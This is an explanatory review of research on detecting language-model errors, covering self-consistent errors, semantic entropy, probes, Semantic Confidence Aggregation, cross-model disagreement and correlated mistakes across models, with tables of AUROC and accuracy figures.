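*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these mistakes self-consistent errors. Its test uses one greedy answer and 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all the samples mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

The low temperature makes agreement more likely. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, and the only other possible answer has 0.2. All 15 samples would give the first answer 4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples would give it 40% of the time. Some self-consistent errors might therefore become inconsistent at a higher temperature.

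Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on SciQ and TriviaQA, using five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the share rises from 25% to 50%.

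They then tested four kinds of detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three were training-free, and the fourth was a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's activations. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
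|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors largely because of how they are defined. If all the samples for a wrong answer agree, a right answer can at best tie with it on agreement, so an agreement score cannot have an AUROC above 0.5. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those scores to select the errors. Token probabilities were only slightly better than chance. P(True) remained somewhat useful, although its AUROC ranged from 0.529 to 0.750 depending on the model and dataset.

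In September 2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found similar errors in newer models. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers on TriviaQA matched all three extra samples, as did two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Three samples are a much weaker test of consistency than 15, since a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time.

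Stated confidence did detect most of these unanimous errors, which agreement misses, at least in this small sample. Its AUROC for DeepSeek was 0.956 over nine errors. Even if the four unanimous errors accounted for all of the shortfall from 1, each would on average have had lower stated confidence than about 90% of the right answers.

### Agreement that depends on the prompt

Some repeated errors come from the way a question is presented. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding reshuffled the answer options on 48 questions to test whether their order mattered. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Changing the order between samples could therefore expose some false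 agreement without outside evidence.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how consistent models are across prompts. They found inconsistency above 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test, and concluded that methods for detecting false answers detect consistency rather than correctness.

Consistency across prompts doesn't guarantee correctness either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply the same concept consistently in related prompts. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

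### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when the model knows the subject well. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about headache drugs in their February 2026 comparison of 15 confidence methods. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times. Still, 18 of the 20 samples are right, but agreement for acetaminophen is only 0.3.

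Wang and colleagues built the MACE benchmark to measure the problem. It has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, covering awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two dates. Changing the dates changes the number of correct answers while keeping the subject and wording the same. The facts come from the Wikidata database, except in mathematics. Ten experts checked the facts that remained after automatic filtering, because correct responses would count as errors if the list of answers were incomplete.

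The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement was about 3 points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. P(True) and stated confidence fell much less and remained too high throughout. Their gap from accuracy narrowed as the number of right answers increased, because accuracy rose.

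The effect was stronger in larger models. When questions had six right answers instead of one, agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model being able to produce more of the right answers, so its answers vary more.

Their remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), adds up the probabilities of all the plausible answers. It finds the total probability $P(C_m)$ of each cluster of answers as semantic entropy does, then computes

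$$\text{SCA}(x) = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that removes unlikely clusters. If the acetaminophen responses have a total probability of 0.3 and the ibuprofen responses 0.6, SCA gives 0.9. The sum is certain to stay at or below 1 only if each distinct response counts once. A threshold of zero worked almost as well as a tuned one, so in practice SCA can skip the clustering and simply add up the probabilities.

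SCA improved only slightly on agreement. On single-answer questions, SCA without a threshold had an AUROC of 0.805 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.802 for agreement. Both AUROCs fell, to 0.767 and 0.753, on a mixture of all four question types, which have different numbers of right answers. Wang and colleagues did not report ECE, so it is unclear whether SCA's scores match its accuracy.

SCA also treats contradictory answers as if they supported each other. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.5 and Sydney 0.4, SCA is 0.9, although at most one of them can be right. It misses self-consistent errors too, and would report 0.97 in the earlier Sydney example.

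### What a second model adds

A second model may have learned the right answer where the first learned a wrong one. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore built a cross-model probe, which runs the question and the first model's answer through the second model and uses the second model's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and the prediction from a probe on the first model.

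Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. It rose from 0.749 to 0.828 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

The size of the second model mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 (Qwen) or 0.845 (Llama), while adding a model with about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 (Qwen) or 0.879 (Llama). With the largest Qwen model, the best weighting gave the first model's activations zero weight.

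The cross-model probe needs labels, but a second model can help without them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and computes the perplexity of the answer's tokens, much as BaseCal does with a base model. High perplexity means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer. On MMLU, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The check takes one pass through the second model and generates no text, so it can use less compute than drawing ten samples.

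On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, however, the first model's entropy did slightly better, at 0.779 compared with 0.750. Gorbett and Jana also used second models that were at least as accurate as the first. Someone who can run the more accurate model on every question might prefer to use its answers directly.

Another option is to measure how much a model's answers differ from those of other models, as Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) did in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Compared with using disagreement among each model's own samples, this raised AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were smaller on some tasks with many acceptable answers, because different models, like samples from one model, can give different answers that are all correct.

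### What documents and labelled answers add

Checking claims against documents can catch false ones that a model states confidently. The September 2026 analysis tested this on 100 claims about 20 people. DeepSeek Flash wrote the claims and stated its confidence in each one. Claude Sonnet 5 compared them with Wikipedia articles without seeing the confidence scores, and the researchers checked every claim that it marked as contradicted. After that check, the articles supported 83 claims, contradicted five and left 12 undecided. The five false claims had an average stated confidence of 83%, and one had at least 90%, so a 90% threshold would have accepted it.

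The automatic check also made many mistakes. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those judgments.

Retrieval-augmented generation uses retrieval differently, giving the model documents before it answers. Ganesh and Shokri found that it reduces false answers but can introduce new inconsistencies. This could affect agreement scores as well as the answers.

Labelled answers to other questions can help a probe recognise when a model is likely to be wrong on a new one. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the probe trained on labels from the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.807 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.664 for P(True). When the probe was trained on labels from the other dataset, its AUROC was 0.749, which cut its advantage over P(True) by about 40%.

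Labels can be wrong too. One TriviaQA reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong on seven questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. But the answer key was correct for most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed.

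### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is less useful if it repeats the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on GPQA.

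| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Pairs among 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | Pairs among 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Ding's figures are based on only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. None of the chance figures account for some wrong options being more tempting than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions rather than from similar training.

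These percentages are much higher than Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because they count only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a second model correctly answers 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the remaining 30%. It then repeats 18% of the first model's errors. An accurate second model can therefore catch many errors even if its mistakes are highly correlated with the first model's.

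Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept the same 4% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If each model's error rate is halved to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both accept 4.2%, so accuracy matters more than correlation here.

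Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. With one type of activation probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. Choosing a second model from another company therefore does not guarantee fewer shared errors.

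Adding more models doesn't eliminate the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. All of them were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%). In another test, all the models were wrong on 10 of 79 GPQA questions when answering in free text, but when they could choose from the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Even when all the models are wrong, they may give different answers, and that disagreement can warn the user.
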